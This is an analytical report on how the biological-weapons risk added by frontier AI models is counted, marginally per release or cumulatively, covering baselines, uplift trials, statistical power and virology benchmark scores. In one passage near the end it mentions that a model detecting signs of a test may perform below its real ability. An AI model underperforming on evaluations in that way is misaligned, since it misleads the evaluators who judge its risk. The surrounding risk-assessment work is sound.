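# Marginal and cumulative accounting of frontier AI models' contribution to biological risk

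## Two ways of counting added risk, and the baselines they use

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, examine whether each new one could help someone make or use a biological weapon. Much of the worry is about people with little scientific training, because a model might provide some of the expertise they lack. Before releasing a model, a company usually asks how much risk it would add.

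Marginal accounting compares a new model with the models people already have, while cumulative accounting compares the present with the world before the first of these models. Each new model may be only slightly more useful to an attacker than the ones already available, so its release adds little risk. After enough releases, the present world could still be a good deal more dangerous than a world without any of these models. Both accounts can be correct, and they can support opposite decisions about the same model.

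### Risk, uplift and safeguards

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood of a harm and its severity. Absolute risk is the total from every source. Some industries limit it directly. The paper cites the American aviation standard, under which a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

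Nobody can estimate the absolute risk of a biological attack with anything like that precision, so most of the discussion is about differences. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) define marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to a baseline. They point out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so the data for an absolute figure are thin, but a comparison can be informative even when both quantities are uncertain. For example, experimenters can find out whether people with a model do better at a laboratory task than people without it, even if they don't know the yearly chance of an attack.

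The term "marginal risk" is used in more than one sense. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the misuse risk that openly released models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, uses a narrower sense in its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, where a marginal assessment compares a model with whatever is already possible at the time, rather than with a standard fixed in some past year. The broad sense is more useful because it requires anyone who gives a figure to name the baseline, without which the figure has no meaning. In that sense, the cumulative contribution of AI is the difference in risk between the world with all the models released so far and a world without them.

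Uplift, a narrower idea than risk, is how much access to an AI model improves a person's or group's ability to do a task. A large uplift need not mean a large risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* cautions that information alone may not get an attacker past practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory and dangerous materials. But people can test uplift, and companies have built their policies around it. A typical policy sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the published policies contain slight variations on one core threshold for biology, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with limited expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. Much of the disagreement about added risk is over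 which other resources to include in that comparison.

Safeguards are measures, such as refusals, filters, access limits and protection of the weights (the model's trained parameters), that stop people from using a model's dangerous capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how older safety-critical industries separate inherent risk, the level before any mitigation, from residual risk, the level that remains afterwards. This distinction matters when comparing models, because two equally capable models can add very different amounts of risk if one of them reliably refuses to help. Anyone comparing them therefore needs to treat both models' safeguards the same way, or say that they haven't.

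An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that users can remove the safety features through further training, and that the developer cannot see who does so. A company can also open a closed model later, but it cannot reverse the release of an open one. As Kapoor and colleagues note, a developer can work with distributors to stop new downloads, but this does not remove existing copies. An open-weight model therefore remains part of the baseline against which people judge every later model, whereas a closed one drops out when its developer withdraws it. However, Tse and colleagues observe that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

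### The baselines

The most intuitive baseline is what the same person could do without AI, using a search engine and the published literature. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents marginal risk as a comparison with standard tools such as internet searches. In a footnote, it rejects comparison with every other available model because models without sufficient safeguards are already widespread. Risk modellers estimate a similar baseline. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), analysts first quantify each parameter of an attack scenario without language models, drawing on historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. They then estimate how much risk the use of language models adds.

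A fixed-year baseline consists of the tools available in a named year. In May 2025, OpenAI's policy used 2021 and Anthropic's used 2023. The Frontier Model Forum says the reason to fix a year is that, if the baseline moves along with general resources, each new model's relative effect may stay constant or even shrink while its absolute capabilities become dangerous. The Forum also doubts that a fixed year can stay useful for long, because the world keeps changing.

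Three other baselines change as AI advances. The first is the developer's own previous model, a natural choice for testing an upgrade. Williams and colleagues give the example of the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second is a competitor's model, on the reasoning that an attacker turned away by one company can go to another. Williams and colleagues find this unusual compared with other industries, and doubt that an aviation company could persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The third is the best open-weight model. The case for including it is stronger than for a competitor's closed model, because no company can withdraw it.

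Evaluators often also compare a model's test score with a human expert's. This comparison helps measure the model's ability, but it doesn't provide a baseline level of risk to subtract when calculating how much risk the model adds.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed the developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which kind they meant. Ziosi and colleagues likewise list several baselines used in the industry, none of which is shared by all the companies.

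The pre-AI baselines divide further into the world as it was in 2021 and today's world with AI removed. The world of 2021 had no current AI models, but it also had the laboratory equipment, commercial services, prices, scientific papers and public-health defences of that year. The Frontier Model Forum makes the general point that threats change over time, in some cases for reasons unconnected with AI. A comparison between today and 2021 includes all of those changes. If biotechnology has become cheaper and easier to use since then, the comparison overstates AI's contribution by including danger that would have arisen anyway. If the screening of orders or the detection of outbreaks has improved, the comparison understates AI's contribution.

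In principle, the right baseline for a cumulative account is today's world without AI, because it isolates what AI has contributed. But nobody has observed that world, and because AI is now part of ordinary search engines and research software, it is not obvious how much of it to remove. The world of 2021 did exist, and there are records of it. An estimate based on historical frequencies is partly observed and partly hypothetical, since the frequencies come from decades with older biotechnology and an analyst has to adjust them to the present. A 2023 baseline poses a small problem because chatbots were already in wide use by then, and an analyst has to decide whether they count.

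### Adding up the releases

A little notation makes the relation between the two accounts exact. Let R(0) be the yearly risk in today's world with AI removed, and let R(k) be the yearly risk once k models are available, with everything else unchanged. Release number k then adds

R(k) − R(k−1).

Adding these differences for all n releases gives

[R(1) − R(0)] + [R(2) − R(1)] + … + [R(n) − R(n−1)] = R(n) − R(0).

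Every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, leaving the cumulative contribution on the right. Marginal accounting therefore gives the same total as cumulative accounting, provided that someone measures every difference and adds them up.

The identity holds whatever the sizes of the differences, some of which could be negative if a model helps defenders more than attackers. The order of release affects each model's share of the total but not the total itself. If two companies release equivalent models a month apart, the earlier one may account for the whole increase and the later one for almost none, though the two are equally dangerous.

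The following example uses invented numbers, not estimates of the real risk, to show how the two ways of counting differ in practice. Suppose that without AI the chance of a serious biological attack is 30 in 10,000 per year, and that five models then appear. Suppose every developer regards an increase as meaningful only if it is at least 10 in 10,000.

| Release | Added by this release | Yearly risk afterwards | Total added since the start |
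|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 41 | 11 |
| 3 | 7 | 48 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 52 | 22 |
| 5 | 8 | 60 | 30 |

All five releases pass, yet the yearly risk doubles from 30 to 60 in 10,000. Over a decade, that raises the chance from about 3% to nearly 6%. If the developers had applied the same threshold of 10 to the total added since the start, the second release would have crossed it. Each developer measured its own difference correctly and reported it honestly, but the rule applies only to single differences, and nobody has applied any rule to their sum. Alaga and Chen warn of this pattern, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep".

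The rule resembles an older principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials, GAMAB, which Ziosi and colleagues mention as a precedent for marginal assessment. Under GAMAB, a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Read strictly, this lets no system add risk, so the total added risk cannot exceed zero. A rule that tolerates any increase below 10 sets no limit on the total. How fast the total grows depends on how many models are released and how close each one comes to 10.

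The same invented numbers show how much the choice of baseline matters for one model. Suppose company A makes releases 1, 3 and 5, company B makes releases 2 and 4, and only release 2 is open-weight. For simplicity, assume that the newest available model alone determines the risk, so removing older ones would change nothing. Assume also that the yearly risk in 2021 was 25, and that the difference from 30 is due to advances in biotechnology unrelated to AI. Company A can then describe its latest model, release 5, in five ways.

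| Baseline | Yearly risk in the baseline | Added by release 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The world of 2021 | 25 | 35 |
| Today's world with AI removed | 30 | 30 |
| The best open-weight model (release 2) | 41 | 19 |
| The developer's own previous model (release 3) | 48 | 12 |
| The competitor's latest model (release 4) | 52 | 8 |

Each figure in the last column is correct for its baseline, and only the comparison with the competitor gives a figure below 10. The first row overstates AI's contribution by 5, the amount that biotechnology added.

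The differences add up to the total only if each developer compares its release with the world immediately before it, including everybody else's models. Suppose instead that each company compares its first model with the world without AI, and each later model with its own previous one. Company A reports increases of 6, 12 and 12, and company B reports 11 and 11. These add up to 52, but the true total is 30, because each company has counted risk that the other's models had already added. So a regulator could not get the cumulative figure by adding the companies' reported numbers unless the reports shared a baseline that made the addition valid.

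## Trials that compare people with and without AI

In an uplift trial, researchers set two groups of people the same biological task and usually give only one group access to AI. They assign people to the groups at random, so the groups should otherwise differ only by chance, and less so as the groups get larger. Most of these trials let everyone use the internet, so they compare AI plus the internet with the internet alone. The difference between the groups therefore includes help that older models could already give as well as whatever the newest one adds.

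Let S(0) be the share of people who succeed at a task with only the internet, and S(n) the share who succeed when they can also use the n models released so far. A trial with an internet-only control group estimates S(n) − S(0). This difference has the same form as the cumulative contribution R(n) − R(0), but it measures ability at one task instead of the yearly risk of an attack. To estimate what the newest model adds to the earlier ones, S(n) − S(n−1), researchers would have to give the control group the earlier models.

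Researchers nevertheless often call the internet-only comparison marginal. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define uplift as the marginal increase in a non-expert's ability relative to public tools alone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes uplift trials as a direct application of marginal uplift, although it assumes control groups with no model at all. This usage is correct in the broad sense of "marginal". But a reader who takes the word in the Frontier Model Forum's narrower sense would conclude that the trial had measured only the effect of the latest release. They would then miss that a small effect is evidence that all the models up to that date had helped people little with that task. They might also attribute a large effect to the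 latest release when it mostly came from older models.

The estimate of AI's cumulative contribution covers only models available by the date of the trial. If researchers give participants a single model, they measure the total contribution only if older models would add nothing to what that model provides. The control group also uses today's databases and scientific papers, so the baseline is closer to today's world without AI than to the world of 2021.

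### Trials of written plans

The largest early trial was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which tested GPT-4, then the company's leading model. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Each person had up to five hours to answer five questions about different stages of making and using a biological weapon. Experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

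With GPT-4, the average accuracy score was 0.88 points out of 10 higher for the biologists and 0.25 higher for the students. Completeness scores were 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. None of the differences was statistically significant, meaning that differences this large would not be very surprising even if GPT-4 had no effect.

The biologists gained more from AI than the students did, but the trial cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the safeguards. OpenAI gave the biologists a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version with its refusals. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the biologists'. A different method of counting found a smaller gap, with 28 affected responses for the students and 17 for the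 biologists.

OpenAI compared the groups on many measures and tasks. With that many comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so OpenAI required stronger evidence for each one. It noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only one tested. It also argued that standard statistical methods mostly guard against false alarms, whereas in a safety test, missing a real effect can be much worse than a false alarm.

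In the same month, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND published a red-team study, in which teams played attackers planning a biological attack. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model from summer 2023. RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time. OpenAI suggested that its own results looked slightly more positive because it had a larger sample, tested individuals instead of teams and used a model that did not refuse requests. But with only 15 teams, RAND could have detected only a very large effect, so the two studies do not really conflict.

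Anthropic ran an uplift trial in 2025 for Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated its stronger safeguards. Gupta and colleagues list the results as ratios. People with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without AI, and people with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released at the same time, scored 1.70 times as high. If both ratios refer to the same control group, dividing one by the other gives the advantage of Opus 4 over Sonnet 4:

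2.53 / 1.70 ≈ 1.5.

Opus 4 raised scores by about 150% relative to no AI and by about 50% relative to Sonnet 4. A trial with three groups can provide both a cumulative and a marginal figure, but unfortunately much of the discussion includes only one of them.

Gupta and colleagues, of Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, also ran their own trial on planning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They recruited people with a little relevant training, which for biology meant at least one college course but no completed degree. Some participants used a model from the start, and others planned without one. A crossover group planned without a model on the first day and used one to revise the plan on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, so the result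 for biology was again null.

Any improvement by the crossover group on the second day combines AI's effect with the benefit of having another day, because nobody revised a plan without a model. The comparison between people who planned with a model and people who planned without one does not have this problem.

### Trials of laboratory and computer work

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported a trial in which people carried out laboratory work rather than only planning it. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together, the tasks resemble the procedure for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but none involved a dangerous pathogen.

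The 76 people in the control group could use the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including those released during the trial. These models ran without their usual safety classifiers. Because participants could choose among so many models, this trial comes closer than the others to measuring AI's total contribution at the time.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed all three central tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from 0.24 to 2.62. The main result is therefore compatible with AI either reducing the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

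The results for the separate tasks were somewhat more favorable to AI. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the control group, but it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in success rates was larger and statistically significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%).

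Because so few people had finished the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps. They also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached the step. These analyses use more of the data than the main result, but the researchers chose the combined model after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned test.

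The figure of 1.42 estimates the combined effect of all the models available in the summer of 2025. By this estimate, they raised a novice's chances at such a task by about 40%, and probably did not multiply them by much more than 2.6. If no release made people worse at the task, no single release up to that date could have added more than the total. This is fairly reassuring about the models of the time, but it does not show how much later models could add.

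Researchers have found much larger gains from AI in work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy, who answered written questions over two months. It also recruited 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, most of whom completed a single longer task. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with AI in this study were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks. The review suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

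This is plausible, since a model can do much of a computer task by itself but cannot do physical laboratory work, though researchers disagree about how much a lack of hands-on skill holds novices back. However, the ratios of 4.16 and 1.42 are not directly comparable, because a ratio depends heavily on how well the control group does. In the laboratory trial, 55.3% of the control group succeeded at growing cells, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.8. A ratio above 4 is possible only where the control group scores below 25%.

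### A trial with AI in both groups

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that used a post-AI baseline, comparing Beam, the company's new open-weight model, with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from another company. Reflection recruited 20 people with no scientific education and no education beyond undergraduate level, and gave Beam to ten of them and Kimi K3 to the other ten. Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus, using only the model they were given. An expert then scored the plans.

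The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3, so the median was zero in both groups. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The other nine averaged about 1.1.

Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small and the difference not statistically significant, and it concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial had no internet-only group, so it could not directly measure uplift over using the internet alone, but it does provide an upper limit. If nobody can score below zero, the average uplift in this sample was at most 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. This supports Reflection's conclusion for most of the participants.

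A rare high score, such as the 56, may matter more than the average because an attack needs only one capable attacker. Without a control group, however, we can't tell whether Kimi K3 made that person's plan possible. The trial also doesn't show that Beam is safer in this respect. If each Beam user had a one-in-ten chance of producing such a plan, the chance that nobody in a group of ten would produce one is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

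Even a much larger trial of this design would not answer the cumulative question. If people did equally well with both models, either neither model helps or both help a great deal. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models, and which question those trials can answer will depend on the control group.

Comparisons between model generations can also mislead, because a model that detects signs of a test may perform below its real ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gathers uplift results for successive models and notes a dip for Claude Opus 4.6, which may not mean that the model was less helpful than its predecessor. Marginal accounting would record such an artefact as a reduction in risk from the new release.

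### What small trials cannot detect

The power of a trial is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for a power of 80%, and they count a difference as detected if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Let p₀ be the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

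n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The factor 7.85 comes from the choice of 80% power and a two-sided 5% test. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference makes the trial about four times as large. To tell a success rate of 6% from one of 7%, researchers would need

7.85 × (0.0564 + 0.0651) / 0.0001 ≈ 9,500 people per group.

The largest of the trials above had 77.

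Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of models raises the success rate by 15% of its previous value. One generation would raise it from 6% to about 7%. Ten generations would multiply it by 1.15¹⁰, or about four, raising it to 24%. The table shows how large a trial would need to be to detect the total gain by comparing people who have the latest models with people who have no AI.

| Generations of models so far | Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
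|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 7% | 9,500 |
| 3 | 6% | 9% | 1,200 |
| 5 | 6% | 12% | 350 |
| 8 | 6% | 18% | 110 |
| 10 | 6% | 24% | 60 |

Small samples are a problem for both cumulative and marginal trials, but a much worse one for marginal trials. After ten generations, a cumulative trial, which has an internet-only control group, could detect the gain with fewer people than Hong and colleagues recruited. A marginal trial, which compares the tenth generation with the ninth, would need about 2,700 people per group to detect a rise in the success rate from about 21% to 24%. If a developer ran only marginal trials, with 75 people per group, any one of them would very probably find no significant difference. The success rate could quadruple over the ten generations even if the developer reported every result honestly.

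This calculation shows only that a series of null results is compatible with a fourfold gain, and it is equally compatible with no gain at all. At 15% per generation, seven generations would multiply success by 2.66, slightly above the top of Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical task. If there were seven or more generations before the summer of 2025, the interval is therefore some evidence against gains that large and steady. Four generations would give 1.75, which is well within the interval. Future gains may not continue at the same rate, since some other obstacle may hold novices back however good the models become.

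The laboratory trial also shows how hard it is to plan for enough statistical power. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were far lower in both groups. Given the control group's rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to a rate of about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

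Recruiting thousands of novices for eight weeks of laboratory work is hardly practical. It is more practical to measure an outcome that more people achieve, as Hong and colleagues did when they tracked the smaller steps within tasks. For the four tasks they analysed this way, they estimated a probability between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further. But this is evidence about the danger only if people who get further would eventually finish, and most of them did not finish within eight weeks.

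### When the control group uses AI

An internet-only control group is useful only if its members do not use AI. This is harder to ensure now that ordinary search engines include AI.

The trials used different methods to keep their control groups from using AI. In 2024, OpenAI told its control group that any use of generative AI, including the AI features that search engines were then introducing, would lead to disqualification. A supervisor watched the biologists' screens in person. Hong and colleagues supplied laptops and phones and used firewalls to block both chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. They also blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend for help. Gupta and colleagues gave their control group a traditional search engine.

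If researchers leave AI search summaries switched on for the control group, they measure how much a chatbot adds for people who already have AI search. This may be a reasonable thing to measure, since an attacker today would have AI search too, but the result leaves out what AI search itself contributes. Two trials a few years apart could both have control groups labelled "internet only" but quite different baselines. The measured uplift might then fall from one trial to the next only because ordinary search had improved.

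The effect of contamination, meaning AI use in the control group, is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a fraction c of the control group uses AI and benefits as much as the people who are supposed to have it. The control group's success rate rises from p₀ to p₀ + c(p₁ − p₀), so the measured difference shrinks to

(1 − c)(p₁ − p₀).

Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference of 21.6 percentage points. If a quarter of the control group had used AI, that group's expected success rate would have risen to 24.2% and the difference would have fallen to 16.2 points. The trial would then have needed about 90% more people to keep the same statistical power. If the whole control group had used AI, the two groups would have been expected to do equally well, however useful AI was.

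In the actual trial, contamination seems to have been slight. Only 4 of the 76 people in the control group reported using AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. People may underreport something they have agreed not to do, but hiding a large effect would take far more AI use than was reported.

The measured difference also shrinks when people in the AI group don't use AI. OpenAI found that a small but significant fraction of those with access to GPT-4 never used it. If d is the fraction of the AI group that goes without, the measured difference becomes (1 − c − d)(p₁ − p₀). OpenAI defended leaving the choice to participants, arguing that a real attacker might also fail to see how useful a model could be. That is a fair defence if the aim is to measure how access to AI affects people like the participants, but it is less convincing for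 estimating what a determined attacker could achieve, because such a person would presumably try the model.

Firewalls cannot remove what people learned from AI before the trial. About half of the students in OpenAI's trial used language models every day outside the experiment, and some of what they knew may have come from those models. This would make the control group do better than people in a world without AI, and so reduce the measured uplift. But people who rely on AI may also be worse at searching and reading without it than if it had never existed, and taking it away for a few hours or weeks would then make AI look more useful than it is. None of these trials measured the size of either effect.

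## Biology test scores from one model to the next

Developers can give every new model the same written test, whereas running an eight-week laboratory trial for each one is impractical. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the model cards that companies publish with their releases and found that automatically graded question-and-answer tests, or benchmarks, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI notes that only benchmarks allow easy numerical comparison over time and between companies. They are therefore the best way to check the premise that each model adds a little biological risk and that the combined increase is large.

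### The Virology Capabilities Test

The most useful series of scores comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the non-profit SecureBio developed to measure practical help with laboratory work. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio excluded general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

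In the usual format, each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. A modest improvement in judging individual statements can therefore nearly triple the score. A model that judges each statement correctly 76% of the time, independently of the rest, gets about 19% of six-statement questions right (0.76⁶), while one that is correct 90% of the time gets about 53% (0.9⁶).

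Virologists averaged 22.1% on VCT questions from their own declared areas of expertise, but this doesn't mean they are bad at virology. The answer key records a consensus among a few experts. SecureBio concluded that individual virologists are worse at identifying this consensus than it had expected, and that the leading models are surprisingly good at it. A model has read the work of the whole field, while each virologist knows the habits of a few laboratories. Outscoring virologists on the VCT is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

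### How large the steps have been

The table lists each model that set a new high score in a series assembled from SecureBio's reports and TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that compiles published results. Scores are rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Date | VCT score | Points above the previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | October 2024 | 34% | 15 |
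| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | 1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 54% | 2 |

The best score rose by 35 points in just over two years. The median step from one top-scoring model to the next was 4 points, the average was about 6, and the largest was 15. The premise that each step is small is therefore only partly right. The last three steps were small and added up to 10 points, but two earlier steps account for 24 of the 35. The difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, was substantial.

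The steps look smaller when the series includes models that set no record. TakeOverBench lists six, including GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and each added nothing relative to the best model already available. Across all twelve models after GPT-4o, the median addition was half a point, but the total is still 35 points. Some models scored lower than their predecessors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 3 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

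Missing models, by contrast, make the steps look larger. SecureBio identifies Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, as the first model to beat the median virologist, but does not give its score. If it scored about 22%, the first step would shrink from 15 points to 12 and the total from 35 to 32. The size of each step also depends on the order of release. TakeOverBench dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to July 2025, although SecureBio had already published results for it alongside o3's. If Gemini 2.5 Pro came before o3, it added 3 points and o3 added 6 instead of 9.

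Differences of a few points also depend on how the evaluators ran the test. Two points on the VCT is about six questions. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at least ten times and reported an uncertainty of 0.3 points, so chance variation between runs is a smaller problem than differences in set-up. In May 2026, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gave a range of 55% to 61% for the latest models, when SecureBio's highest score on the full test was 52%. The top of that range is nine points higher, more than double any step since o3. The evaluators may have used different tools or a different selection of questions.

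For this reason, the best source for a long series is a single evaluator using a single method. SecureBio launched a public dashboard in June 2026 that covers nine companies and more than three years of models, all tested with the same configuration. But even a single evaluator sometimes has to change the test. In July 2026, SecureBio issued a revised VCT with 279 questions. Reflection AI used the 107 text-only questions, on which experts scored 21.1%, to compare open-weight models. Those results belong to a new series, so they cannot be added to the end of the table.

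Companies also describe small steps without putting numbers on them. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on which biological requests models should refuse, reports that Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 in biological risk, and acknowledged that Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7. Both statements may be accurate, but neither gives the size of the difference, so a reader can't add up a series of such statements to find the total change.

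### Jumps, and the part that reasoning played

The best score on the VCT rose by 25 points in the eleven months to April 2025 and by 10 points in the next fourteen months.

The arrival of reasoning models may explain the early jumps in scores, but the size of the gain depends on which earlier model is the baseline. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, and o1 was one of the first. It scored 16 points above GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, which was the largest jump in the series. It scored only 1 point above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model available at the time, which was not a reasoning model either.

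Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, had already matched or beaten virologists, so SecureBio rejects the idea that reasoning models gave AI its lead. Still, reasoning probably helped. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released after o1 but without o1's reasoning training, scored 28%, 7 points below o1. The next model to set a record after o1 was o3, which is also a reasoning model.

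The improvement from one model to the next also varies by test. In SecureBio's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 by about 2 points on the VCT, about 4 on a test of molecular biology, and about 9 on World-Class Biology, which requires written answers about matters that only a handful of specialists know. Someone who looked only at the VCT would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model set a record on these three tests but not on the fourth, which concerns particular human pathogens. In a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Bryce Cai of SecureBio showed scores rising on every biology test in the group's dashboard, including tests that others had developed.

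Refusals can make a model appear less capable than it is, which can hide part of an improvement between models or create a false one. GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 63% on the World-Class Biology questions it answered, but it refused around 16% of them. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score falls to about 53%, the same as GPT-5.5's in SecureBio's pre-release tests. The higher figure is a better guide to what someone could get from the model after defeating its safeguards, though it may be too high if the model refused the harder questions.

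The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 frontier systems, found a similar trend with its own questions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, puts the expert score on its biology questions at 38% in one place and at 40–50% in another. By either figure, a model first passed the experts in 2024, and later models have scored far higher. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* reports AISI's estimate that models can be up to 90% more effective than experts at troubleshooting experiments. This is consistent with the VCT, where o3's score was 98% higher than the virologists' average.

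### When the scale runs out

A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), an older benchmark, covers theoretical knowledge relevant to biological and other weapons. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that o1 scored around 87% on it and human experts 60%, so later models could improve on o1 by at most about 13 points. On the VCT, o1 scored only 35%.

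Comparisons with experts reach their maximum before test scores do. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than 75% of the virologists and o3 did better than 94%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all did better than every virologist, so this comparison shows no improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher. A policy based only on whether a model exceeds experts would miss any improvement after that point.

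A score of 54% on the VCT is too far from 100% for ordinary saturation to explain the slower progress since April 2025. But the highest achievable score may be below 100%, because some of the experts' answers may be wrong. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with those answers, and it has asked how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. If the answer key were wrong on one question in ten, a model with perfect knowledge would score 90%, and the test would saturate sooner. Near that maximum, a better model could score lower than one that had learned the experts' mistakes.

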